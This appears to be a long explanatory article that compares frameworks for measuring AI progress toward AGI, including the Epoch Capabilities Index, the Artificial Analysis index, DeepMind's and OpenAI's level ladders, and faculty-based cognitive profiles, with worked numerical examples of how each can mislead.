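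METR, which evaluates AI models, publishes their time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. When Epoch AI launched its index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. A straight line on Epoch AI's chart and an exponential curve on METR's can therefore describe the same progress.

### A speed with no finishing line

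The index is good for measuring rates of change. Ho and colleagues found that capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67) among models that were the most capable at their release. On their scale, the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort are 0.84 units apart. If that gap equals 20 points on the public index, the rate is about 13 points a year.

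This average combines a slower period and a faster one. When the researchers fitted a trend line with one bend, the best fit placed the bend in April 2024, with growth of 0.35 units a year before it and 0.69 after. The news site Aigazine gives Epoch AI's December 2025 figures as 8.1 points a year before the bend and 15.3 after. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI May 2026 Data* puts the later rate at about 15.5.

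It is less clear how much the bend proves. When Ho and colleagues tested their procedure for detecting accelerations on simulated data that contained none, it reported one in 38% of cases on average. They recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further investigation. The measured increase, by a factor of 1.95, also fell just short of their threshold of 2. The later figures make a lasting change more plausible, but they draw on many of the same results, so they are not independent confirmation. Developers may also have become better at training models for the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, which would raise the index faster than it raised ability on other tasks.

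Even a perfectly measured rate of progress is not enough to work out how far away AGI is, because that also requires a score at which a system counts as AGI, and Epoch AI has not named one. Ho and colleagues suggest reading score differences as multiples of the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which many users have experienced. For example, o1-mini, a small reasoning model from 2024, was half a jump ahead of GPT-4. But they admit it is hard to say what a system two jumps beyond today's best could do.

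One could try to add a threshold by giving people the same benchmarks and fitting their capability alongside the models'. Each person would need to take enough of the benchmarks for a stable estimate, and the threshold would depend on who took part. The threshold would also cover only the abilities the benchmarks test. None of the 38 benchmarks in the paper tests memory between sessions, so a model could exceed the human capability score without having that kind of memory.

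The separate indices that Epoch AI publishes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity do not fill this gap. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model that scores 160 overall. The indices compare models with one another, and Epoch AI scales them all to the same level as the general index, so they cannot reveal a weakness that every model shares.

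### Missing results and moving scores

Ho and colleagues set the error bars for each model by finding how far they could move its capability score before the overall fit became 5% worse. These bars show how sensitive the fit is to that score, but they do not give a probability. The current index uses a Bayesian model to estimate a range of plausible values for each capability score, and Epoch AI publishes the average of those values with a 90% credible interval. If the Bayesian model's assumptions hold, there is a 90% probability that the true value lies within that interval. The two anchors have no interval because their values are fixed by convention, and every other interval describes a position relative to them.

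The interval does not reflect some of the more serious doubts. It is calculated on the assumption that the available results are a fair sample and that a single number can describe a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say the latter is "of course not the case", though they found the simplification useful.

A model qualifies for the index if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. The fit uses only the results that exist and does not count missing ones as zeros. This is fairer to models that few people have tested, but companies could exploit it by publishing only flattering results. Epoch AI acknowledges this risk and tries to limit it by running its own evaluations and collecting scores from independent leaderboards, which publish bad results as well as good ones. It has no comparable remedy for developers who train towards particular benchmarks. Some evidence suggests that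 makers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind.

Test conditions also vary, since the outside results generally come from different harnesses. Aigazine reports that since March 2026, Epoch AI has given each model one score based on its best results across all settings. A model tested in many configurations therefore has more chances to get a high score than a model tested in only one.

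An inflated result can also raise another model's capability score. Suppose Y would have scored 80% on the easy test but got 90% because its training data included similar questions. With 80%, Y would be at 114 and the hard test at 128, so Z would be at 128 too. Y's contaminated result has raised Z by 8 points, although Z never took the easy test. The effect is largest where few models link two groups of tests. Anthropic's private version of the index adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a reference page called *Epoch AI*, few results connect those benchmarks with the public ones, so Anthropic's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

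Old scores also move when new results arrive, because Epoch AI refits all the results together each time. Suppose a fourth model, W, scores 80% on the easy test and 20% on the hard one. Its results imply that the tests are about 28 points apart, while Y's imply 36. A least-squares fit to all six results gives a gap of about 31, and Z drops from 136 to 131 even though nobody retested it. The anchors are fixed, so if new evidence suggested that GPT-5 was weaker than previously thought, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would shift instead.

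At the launch, one reader asked how Epoch AI would adapt the index once today's benchmarks were saturated, and called it a mistake to exclude models from before 2023. The reader argued that adding older, saturated benchmarks would extend the series backwards and show that the method would work through such a change. Epoch AI replied that it planned to keep the two anchors as it added benchmarks, and to let users choose their own subset of tests and see how the results changed. It now warns in its documentation that it may revisit the anchors. A change that only relabelled the scale would be harmless, but anyone who had recorded an old score would need to convert it.

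### The changing basket of Artificial Analysis

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a weighted average of tests that the firm chooses and runs itself, with no fitted values for capability or difficulty. Version 5.0.1, introduced in November 2026, combines nine tests in four categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each category counts for 25%, and each test for between 5% and 15%.

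The great advantage of such an index is that all models take the same tests under the same conditions, and anyone can trace where a point came from. In September, GPT-6 Astra led GPT-5.6 Sol by six points on version 4.3. Artificial Analysis reported that Astra's hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%, which added about two points at that component's weight of 5%. Astra also led by 19 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a computer terminal, and this added about two more at a weight of 10%. Together, the two components accounted for roughly two-thirds of Astra's overall lead.

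The firm first converts some components to percentages. It measures performance on multi-week office projects in Elo, which has no natural maximum, so it subtracts 500 from the rating and divides the result by 2,000. A rating of 1,000 then counts as 25%, and 2,500 counts as 100%. Choosing a different range would have changed the totals. A score of 100 on the whole index would mean the highest possible mark on every current component, but the firm does not equate that with AGI.

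Like any average, the total can hide uneven scores. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka lists Mistral Large 4 with 26 points overall, but 40.6 in knowledge work and 13.0 in science.

The main difficulty for anyone interested in progress is that the basket keeps changing. Late in 2025, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the lead on version 3.0 with 73 points, according to Aigazine. In January 2026 the firm dropped three older tests and added harder ones. GPT-5.2 still came first, but with 50 points, as reported in The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie*. By June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had Claude Fable 5 in the lead with 60 on version 4.1. The highest published scores since then continue the pattern:

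| Date | Version | Leading model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3.0 | GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro | 73 |
| January 2026 | 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 50 |
| June 2026 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 |
| Early September 2026 | 4.1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 |
| September 2026 | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 |
| November 2026 | 5.0 or 5.0.1 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |

A line through these points would make AI look less capable in November 2026 than a year earlier. Astra's fall from 61 to 53 in September is part of the same pattern, but it spans two revisions. Version 4.2 had already added the office projects and a test on long professional documents, and removed GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

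Artificial Analysis gives good reasons for these changes. It wants tasks closer to real work, more private questions that developers cannot train on, and less saturation. The latest basket is probably the most useful for a buyer choosing between current models. But a revision can change scores even if it leaves the tests alone. In August, the firm replaced the AI models that grade some of the answers. Most totals changed by less than a point, but one version of Meta's Muse Spark rose by 2.7 points (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

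Statisticians who compile price indices also have to change their baskets of goods. They calculate the old and new versions for the same period and rescale one to match the other. This method works for a capability index only if a revision affects all models alike, and the September revisions did not. Astra lost about 8 points, Fable 5.1 about 13 and GPT-5.6 Sol about 14. A trend line joined at Astra's scores would differ from one joined at Sol's, and the index provides no way to tell which is right.

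Rerunning the older models on the current version avoids the join. But each revision that makes the tests harder pushes those models' scores closer to zero, where the models become as hard to tell apart as X and other weak models would be on the hard test. Epoch AI can keep the saturated tests in its fit, where they still separate the older models.

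## Placing a system on one ladder of levels

A level taxonomy, unlike a capability index, has built-in thresholds. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024) proposes one modelled on the levels of driving automation. Its levels run from Level 0, no AI, to Level 5, a system that outperforms every human. All eight authors worked at Google DeepMind, including Shane Legg, who helped popularise the term AGI. They posted the first version in November 2023 and the latest revision in September 2025.

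### Six principles and six levels

Morris and colleagues reviewed nine earlier definitions and accounts of AGI, from the Turing test to OpenAI's Charter, and drew six principles from them. The first is to judge a system by what it can do and ignore how it works, so an AGI need not be conscious or think like a person. The second requires both breadth and depth. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued that the chatbots of 2023 were already AGI because they could handle a wide range of topics and tasks. Morris and colleagues reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably doesn't yet perform those tasks well enough.

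Under the third principle, an AGI needs to do only mental tasks, which include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical abilities make a system more general but aren't required. Yann LeCun's comparison with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours of practice is therefore relevant to this scheme because of how quickly the teenager learns, not because of the driving.

The fourth principle is that demonstrating an ability is enough, whether or not anyone deploys the system. A definition that required AI to replace a certain share of workers would partly measure laws and public attitudes. The fifth is to test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score automatically. The sixth is to describe the path to AGI as well as the endpoint, so that people with different definitions can use the same scale.

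The levels measure depth, while breadth has only two categories. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and a general system handles a wide range of mental tasks, including learning new ones.

| Level | Required performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini (all 2023) |
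| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue (chess), AlphaGo (Go) | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold (protein structures), Stockfish (chess) | None yet |

Morris and colleagues also place existing definitions of AGI on the ladder. The one used by Agüera y Arcas and Norvig corresponds to Level 1. Several others, including Legg's own, fit Level 2 best, so that level is the closest the scheme comes to an AGI threshold. The definition in OpenAI's Charter, which requires outperforming humans at most paid work, matches Level 4. Two people could therefore agree that a system was at Level 2 and still disagree about whether to call it AGI, but they would know that they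 disagreed about the meaning of the term.

The match between the Charter's definition of AGI and Level 4 is debatable, since a system that does better than the median worker arguably already outperforms humans. But if the match is right, and if Greg Brockman had the Charter in mind when he said that AGI had arrived, his claim was much stronger than ARC-AGI-3 can support. That test compares a system with the median member of the public on one set of games, while Level 4 requires the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most mental tasks.

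### Who counts as a skilled adult

From Level 2 upwards, systems are compared with adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, this means adults who are literate and fluent in English. Without this restriction, a system could rank highly at a skill just because most people lack it. For example, most people know no Finnish, so a program that knew a few hundred Finnish words would read it better than most of humanity, but worse than nearly everyone who can read Finnish.

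It is less clear where skill begins. A chess program as good as the median person who knows the rules would lose to almost any club player. Whether the program counts as Competent depends on whether the percentiles are based on everyone who knows the rules or only on club players, and Morris and colleagues do not say how to choose.

"Levels of AGI" doesn't always follow its own rule of comparing systems only with people who have the relevant skill. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the model produces better images than most people can draw. That compares DALL-E 2 with the general public, most of whom draw badly, so it does not show that the model was better than 90% of people who can draw. DALL-E 2 also sometimes gave hands the wrong number of fingers.

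Morris and colleagues add that DALL-E 2 might be only Competent in practice, because most users could not write the prompts that brought out its best work. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 raise the same problem. The fourth principle favours rating a system on the best performance anyone can get from it, and the fifth favours rating it on its performance in ordinary use, so anyone rating a system has to decide which of the two its level describes.

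High percentiles are also hard to establish. In a sample of 100 skilled adults, the 99th percentile depends on the scores of the best one or two. No sample of ordinary size can establish Level 5, because someone outside the sample may be better than everyone in it.

### How many tasks are "most"?

A general system's level is the performance it reaches on most cognitive tasks. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged that leading chatbots were Competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, but only Emerging at most others, including mathematics and tasks that require factual accuracy. They therefore rated the chatbots Level 1, or "Emerging AGI".

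"Levels of AGI" describes its ratings of AI systems as approximate and says that an unambiguous classification would require a standardised benchmark, which it does not propose. The paper's 2025 revision renamed Level 4, formerly "Virtuoso", but still gives the chatbots of 2023 as its examples of Level 1. The paper therefore does not show where GPT-5 or GPT-6 Astra belongs.

Even with a benchmark, a system's level would depend on what "most" means. Suppose a benchmark has ten tasks, and a system reaches the 99th, 99th, 97th, 92nd, 90th, 75th, 60th, 40th, 20th and 5th percentiles of skilled adults. If "most" means more than half, the system must reach a level on six tasks. Its sixth-best result is the 75th percentile, so it is at Level 2. If "most" means at least eight in ten, it must reach the level on eight tasks. Its eighth-best result is the 40th percentile, below the 50th that Level 2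 requires, so it is at Level 1.

| Meaning of "most" | Tasks needed | Deciding result | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least half | 5 | 90th percentile | 3 |
| More than half | 6 | 75th percentile | 2 |
| At least seven in ten | 7 | 60th percentile | 2 |
| At least eight in ten | 8 | 40th percentile | 1 |
| At least nine in ten | 9 | 20th percentile | 1 |
| All | 10 | 5th percentile | 1 |

The last row assumes that even the worst-performing skilled adults do at least as well as an unskilled person. Depending on the rule, the same ten results can put the system one level above or one level below the level that fits many definitions of AGI.

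The paper can be read to support either a loose rule or a strict one. It allows testers to assume, for practical purposes, that a system has reached a level if it passes the majority of the benchmark at that level. A few lines later, the authors expect the necessary share to be "a very high percentage", though probably not 100%. They also write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it has not reached a level, but they don't specify how many tasks. They leave the necessary share as an open research question.

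"Levels of AGI" argues against requiring 100% because people are also uneven but still generally intelligent. If being good at one task made a person no more likely to be good at another, then by a rough calculation, among adults who have all ten skills, about 38% would reach the median on at least six tasks, 5% on at least eight and 0.1% on all ten. The real shares would be higher, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. But most adults lack at least one of the skills, so a rule requiring all ten would deny the label "Competent" to many generally intelligent people.

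A loose rule has the opposite problem. If "most" means more than half, the system in the example could fail its four weakest tasks completely and stay at Level 2. One of those tasks might be learning something new and remembering it the next day, on which GPT-5 scored zero in the AGI Score. Morris and colleagues call the ability to learn new tasks a key prerequisite for generality, but they leave open whether a benchmark should require any particular task.

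The system's level also depends on how the benchmark is divided into tasks. Suppose the benchmark's makers split one of the tasks on which the system scores at the 99th percentile into two, and the system gets the same result on both halves. Six tasks are still more than half of the new total of eleven, but the sixth-best result is now at the 90th percentile, so the system rises to Level 3 without having improved. The Epoch Capabilities Index has a similar weakness.

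Morris and colleagues want a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding tasks, because nobody can list everything a general system might do. New tasks make it harder for developers to train for the test. But testers looking for weaknesses will tend to add tasks that current systems fail. Four such additions would lower the system in the example to Level 1, even under the more-than-half rule.

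### Progress within and between levels

A level has a specific meaning once the tasks, the comparison groups and the required share of tasks are fixed. Under the eight-in-ten rule, a Level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult on at least eight of the ten tasks. An AGI Score of 57% is less specific, because many different combinations of strengths and gaps add up to 57.

The rule also determines what a system needs to reach the next level. Under the eight-in-ten rule, the system in the example is one task short of Level 2, so its developers could get there by raising either its 40th-percentile or its 20th-percentile result to the 50th percentile. They would need the individual results to know this, because a system rated Level 1 could be anywhere from one to eight tasks short.

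A system's level does not show progress made within that level. Suppose the developers raise the results at the 75th and 60th percentiles to the 89th, and the three weakest results to the 49th. The average percentile rises from 68 to 80, and the system no longer has a serious weakness, but under the eight-in-ten rule it is still at Level 1. If one of the three weakest results then rises by one percentile, the system reaches Level 2. A chart of its level over time would show a long period without change and then a jump, although most of the improvement happened before the jump.

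There is also no reason to think the steps are equal. If a skill follows a bell curve, the 90th percentile is about 1.3 standard deviations above the median, and the 99th is about one standard deviation above the 90th. The step from the 99th percentile to Level 5 has no fixed size, because it depends on how good the best person in the world is. Someone who is one in a million is about 2.4 standard deviations above the 99th percentile.

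Those distances describe differences between people and may have little to do with how hard each step is for a developer. A training method that lifts a system to the median might soon take it to the 99th percentile, or it might stop improving it at the 60th. Morris and colleagues expect that progress between levels may be uneven and may speed up once a system can learn new skills.

### OpenAI's five kinds of activity

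OpenAI's ladder ranks systems by the kind of thing they do rather than by percentile. Bloomberg's *OpenAI scale ranks progress toward `human-level' problem solving* reports that the company presented the ladder to employees in July 2024 as a work in progress. Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* (2024) lists the short definitions in an OpenAI document, which are looser than Bloomberg's descriptions.

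| Level | Definition in the document | Bloomberg's description |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Chatbots | Conversational language | Talks with people in ordinary language |
| 2: Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Solves basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3: Agents | Can take actions | Spends several days taking actions for a user |
| 4: Innovators | Can aid in invention | Comes up with new innovations |
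| 5: Organizations | Can do the work of an organisation | Can do the work of an organisation |

The differences can change a rating. A program that books a restaurant table takes actions, but it does not work for several days. At Level 4, aiding an inventor is much easier than inventing. If the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds up, Claude has clearly aided in a discovery, but a judge would have to know which ideas were Claude's to decide whether it came up with one.

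Axios worried that AI companies were only replacing one vague term with another, since "human-level problem solving" could be as hard to define as AGI. DeepMind's ladder also leaves much undefined, but its percentiles at least specify how well a system must perform. By contrast, an agent that works for several days and gets most of the job wrong might still reach OpenAI's Level 3.

The order of the levels is also open to question, because an activity does not always depend on the one before it. An agent that cannot solve problems would be of little use, but a system can contribute to discoveries without being able to run errands for days. AlphaFold, which DeepMind's scheme places at Level 5 among narrow systems, predicts protein structures but cannot hold a conversation. If a general model were similarly uneven, it would get a higher level when rated by the most advanced activity it can do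 than when it must also be able to do every activity below that one.

The two ladders also treat autonomy differently. Morris and colleagues give it a separate scale, although Axios wrote that neither ladder addressed it. The scale runs from no AI through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels of autonomy possible, but users may prefer a lower one for safety, education or enjoyment. In DeepMind's scheme, a very capable model that only answers questions could be an Expert AGI that people use as a consultant. On OpenAI's ladder, a system moves up a level by acting independently, so it is unclear whether the same model should count as an agent if its developer does not let it act.

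In *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, Goldman (2024) asked where AGI was on the scale. OpenAI's definitions don't specify which level counts as AGI. Level 5 seems too late for a human-level threshold, because no single person can do the work of a whole organisation. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later said that for each of the five levels, one could find people who would call it AGI. In a January 2025 interview quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman*, he said he hoped the levels would give "some more specific grounding on where we are" than a yes-or-no question about AGI.

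OpenAI used the levels to describe its own progress. In July 2024, its executives put the company at Level 1, close to Level 2. Two months later, Altman placed o1, its first reasoning model, at the beginning of Level 2 and expected it to enable Level 3 "relatively quickly", according to Axios' *Altman previews big leaps ahead for OpenAI's Strawberry* (2024).

It is unclear whether the company still uses the levels internally, but its executives have more recently described progress in other ways. In the week of Astra's launch, TMTPost's Chinese-language article *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reported that OpenAI executives considered the journey to AGI 80% complete. A position on a ladder of activities can't be converted into a percentage, because nobody has established how much of the progress toward AGI each level represents.

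In November, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may surpass people, with perplexity as the shared measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI calls it the "closest approximation of model IQ". It can reflect improvements too small to move a model up a level. But a perplexity score alone does not show whether a model can work for several days or invent anything, which the levels were meant to describe.

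### A gate for every ability

A level taxonomy can also be designed so that strong results don't make up for weak ones. In *The Geometry of Benchmarks*, Chojecki (2025) divides abilities into families, such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and tests each family with several batteries, or sets of tasks. A system's result in a family is its score on the worst battery. If it scores 0.8, 0.7 and 0.3 on three memory batteries, its result for memory is 0.3.

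Each level sets a threshold for each family, which Chojecki calls a level gate. The rule for reaching level ℓ is

F(f) ≥ θ(f, ℓ) for every family f

where F(f) is the system's result in family f and θ(f, ℓ) is the threshold for that family at that level. The system must also stay above the thresholds when testers make controlled changes to the tasks or the test environment.

Chojecki gives no numerical thresholds, but DeepMind's percentiles can serve as thresholds. If each of the ten tasks in the earlier example is a separate family, the system is at Level 1 because of its result at the 5th percentile. To reach Level 2, it would have to raise all three of its weakest results to the median. It needed to raise only one under the eight-in-ten rule, and it was already at Level 2 under the more-than-half rule.

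When the gates are equally high for every family, a system's level depends only on its lowest result. A zero causes numerical problems in Fourati's formula but not here, because a system with no memory between sessions fails the memory gate.

Gates also make it harder to raise a rating by training for a single test, because the other batteries in the same family still count. Each family has its own threshold, so the designer can set a low one for an ability that matters less or that tools can replace. Choosing these thresholds involves much the same judgements as choosing weights for an average.

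When a system's worst battery determines its result, adding a battery can lower that result but never raise it, so a thoroughly tested system may look worse than one that testers have barely examined. A single faulty test, perhaps one with wrong answers in its answer key, could lower every system's result. Fair comparisons would require giving all systems the same batteries and checking those batteries carefully.

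Chojecki sketches five levels of autonomous AI, from narrow systems that need human oversight at every step, through task-specific tool users, broadly capable assistants, and agents that can plan, learn and adapt across many families of tasks, to AGI. He defines AGI by sustained, autonomous self-improvement, measured by the rate at which a system's capability changes. The top level therefore depends on how fast a system is improving as well as how capable it is. A system that matched skilled adults at every mental task but did not improve itself would fall short of Chojecki's AGI, though Morris and colleagues would rate it at least Competent.

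The paper rates no systems, so it is unknown how today's models would do or whether the gates would separate them usefully. If every current model fails the same gate, they will all have the same level, however much they differ elsewhere. Chojecki treats the full list of family results as the primary measure and a single score as optional. Morris and colleagues likewise recommend that developers publish the levels a model reaches on different tasks. A cognitive framework that Google DeepMind published in 2026 also focuses on separate abilities.

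## Rating each ability separately

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide general intelligence into ten faculties and propose rating a system on each against a sample of people. Their co-authors include Meredith Ringel Morris and Shane Legg, who also worked on DeepMind's levels. Burnell and colleagues argue that earlier attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including the AGI Score, cover too little of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people.

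### Ten faculties

| Faculty | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in sensory information | Counting the objects in a picture |
| Generation | Producing text, speech or actions | Controlling a mouse and keyboard |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring a distraction |
| Learning | Acquiring knowledge and skills | Picking up a skill by watching someone |
| Memory | Keeping and retrieving information over time | Remembering to buy milk once in the shop |
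| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deducing what follows from a set of rules |
| Metacognition | Monitoring one's own thinking | Recognising that an answer is a guess |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards a goal | Dropping a plan that no longer works |
| Problem solving | Finding effective solutions in a particular field | Fixing a fault in a program |
| Social cognition | Interpreting social information and responding to it | Working out what a customer really wants |

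The first eight are building blocks. Burnell and colleagues call the last two "composite faculties" because they require a system to use several of the others together. A system that negotiates a refund, for example, has to remember the earlier messages, work out what the other side will accept and hold back any remark that would spoil the deal.

Unlike the AGI Score's ten domains, the list leaves out speed, because speed depends partly on hardware and network connections. Burnell and colleagues recommend measuring it across all the tasks instead. They also separate learning from memory. A system that can't take in new facts fails on learning, and one that takes them in but then loses them fails on memory. GPT-5 would fail on memory, and arguably on learning too, since Burnell and colleagues want a system to retain what it learns.

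They describe the list as a starting point. Some human abilities may turn out not to matter in a machine, and machines already have some that people lack, such as sensing their surroundings with lasers.

### From tasks to percentiles

The protocol has three stages. In the first, evaluators give the system a broad set of tasks, several for each faculty. Each task should target a specific ability, so that a failure points to a particular weakness. The tasks should also vary in format and in how hard people find them. The test items should be private, because a system that has already seen the answers may succeed through recall alone. An independent third party should audit both the tasks and the results.

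In the second stage, a large sample of people do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, response format and tools. In the third, the evaluators calculate the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. The ten percentages make up the system's cognitive profile.

Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, because people use the whole system. This is a reason to use the higher of GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, if users get the same features. But a system's measured intelligence then depends on its harness. Burnell and colleagues compare this to concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent. Tools can also change what a task measures. For example, a question about a historical event no longer tests memory if the system can look up the answer.

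Burnell and colleagues recommend that the human sample represent adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma in the United States. They want to capture a wide range of human ability. They also want the results to be relevant to real-world situations, which often require knowledge and skills that people fully develop only as adults, typically with the help of formal education.

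"Levels of AGI" instead compares a system with adults who have the skill in question, and the two standards can give very different results. Suppose 3% of the sample are lawyers. A system that answers legal questions better than 97% of the sample might still be worse than every lawyer in it. It would rate highly in the profile but fall short of Level 2, which requires performing at least as well as the median skilled adult.

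On the other hand, the new baseline doesn't require deciding who counts as skilled. If the same people do all the tasks, it can also show how uneven each person's abilities are, which is impossible when the comparison group changes from one skill to the next.

### Three example profiles

Burnell and colleagues give three examples of what a profile might show. The systems and human scores in their charts are hypothetical.

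| Profile | What Burnell and colleagues conclude |
|---|---|
| Below the human median on at least one faculty | The system has significant weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real-world situations |
| Above the median on all ten | It can match at least 50% of the sample and will probably do well in many real-world situations |
| At the 99th percentile on all ten | It can match almost anyone in the sample, but this needs further scrutiny because no sample captures the full range of human ability |

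The conclusion about the second profile is true of each faculty separately, but it doesn't mean that the system matches half the people in the sample on all ten. A system exactly at the median on every faculty matches a person on all ten only if that person is at or below the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about 0.1% of people would meet that condition. The real share would be higher, but it could reach 50% only if the same half of the sample scored below the median on every faculty.

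The third profile supports a much stronger conclusion. At most 1% of people in the sample outperform such a system on any one faculty, so at most 10% outperform it on one or more of the ten. The system therefore does at least as well as 90% of the sample on all ten, however closely the faculties are related.

Burnell and colleagues do not label any of the three profiles AGI. They expect many other profile shapes because AI abilities are jagged, and they cite separate 2026 work by Morris and others on this point.

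### The search for missing tests

Building a real profile requires tests for all ten faculties. Burnell and colleagues found useful benchmarks for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but large gaps in the benchmarks for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the useful benchmarks are fully public, so developers may have trained their models on them.

To help fill the gaps, Google launched a competition in March 2026 on Kaggle, its platform for data-science contests. Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced it in a blog post, also called *Measuring progress toward AGI*, and invited entrants to design tests for executive functions or for the four of those areas other than perception and knowledge. The prizes totalled $200,000, and the results were due on 1 June.

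One of the four grand prizes went to GAUGE, a test of metacognition, according to Eros Innovation's *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize* (2026), a press release from the winners' employer. GAUGE measures how accurately a model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when unsure. A test of stated confidence alone would miss cases where a model expresses doubt but then acts as if it had none. The winners tried GAUGE on eight models from four families.

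It is hard to design a test that isolates one ability. *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by one of the two creators of Turn Bench, describes a set of simple strategy games that won a prize for executive functions. In some of the games, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. In one game, the model Claude Haiku wrote that committing to the farm had been a critical mistake, but it kept building on the grounds that it had to finish what it had started. Because the model identified its error but didn't change its plan, the game revealed something about its metacognition as well as its executive functions.

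The two winning tests provide tasks, but the protocol also requires results from a large, representative sample of people. Only five people tried Turn Bench's battle games, and they found them trivial. The creator also acknowledges having no evidence that success in the games carries over to practical work. Nobody appears to have published a full ten-faculty profile of a real system.

### Many tasks behind one rating

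Even a complete profile would contain composite scores, because each faculty's rating combines the results of many tasks. Another competition entry shows what this can hide. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026) describes a test of planning in which models assign employees to shifts. Conventional software can calculate the best possible schedule, so a model's answer gets a score from 0 to 100 according to how close it comes. The problems range from 105 shift assignments to 3,360. These were the four leading models in April 2026:

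| Model | Average | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 84.2 | 100.0 | 98.9 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.4 | 97.7 | 85.4 | 31.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 71.1 | 99.9 | 73.9 | 39.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 63.1 | 88.1 | 53.6 | 47.6 |

Gemini solved the small problems perfectly but lost nearly half the marks on the large ones, which is hard to tell from its average of 84.2. The models' ranking also depends on the size of the problem. Claude Opus 4.6 came fourth of these models on average but second on large problems, where GPT-5.4 came last. Someone who needs a schedule for a hospital would therefore want a different ranking from someone who needs one for a café.

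Planning is only one part of executive functions, which also include inhibition and cognitive flexibility. If evaluators average the three, good planning can make up for poor inhibition, just as mathematics can make up for missing memory in the AGI Score. Burnell and colleagues leave the choice of method open, but suggest that item response theory could be more robust than simply combining the results. Evaluators would still have to choose which tasks to include, as with the Epoch Capabilities Index.

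Evaluators must also decide how to treat inconsistent answers. In November 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of 544 elementary questions about text and images, grouped into sets of four variants. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* says the exam tests whether a model can answer simple questions, and slight variations of them, every time. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single attempt. The five averaged 85.6% on a stricter measure, which required correct answers to all four variants across repeated attempts.

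Both figures describe the same models. The stricter one is more relevant to work with many steps, because a system with a 97% chance of getting each step right is more likely than not to make a mistake in 23 independent steps. Kaggle described the results as "jagged intelligence", though confirming that would require a human baseline. Even without one, a breakdown by ability is useful because it shows that most of the weakness lay in perception. Visual errors, such as miscounting objects, accounted for 73% of the wrong answers.

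### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a beta version of its AI Capability Indicators in June 2025. The indicators rate AI on nine scales with five levels each. Level 1 covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as retrieving web pages in a search engine. Level 5 requires AI to reproduce every aspect of the corresponding human ability.

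A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment specialists worked on the scales, and 25 other researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The experts used formal tests where these existed, along with competition results and analyses of individual systems. They relied on their own judgement where tests were lacking, as in social interaction and creativity, and for many of the upper levels. The ratings describe the state of the art in November 2024:

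| Scale | Level | Systems behind the rating |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | Language models such as GPT-4o, at the lower edge of the level |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o, and social robots such as Sony's AIBO |
| Problem solving | 2 | Rule-based systems for tasks such as logistics planning |
| Creativity | 3 | AlphaZero, which taught itself board games |
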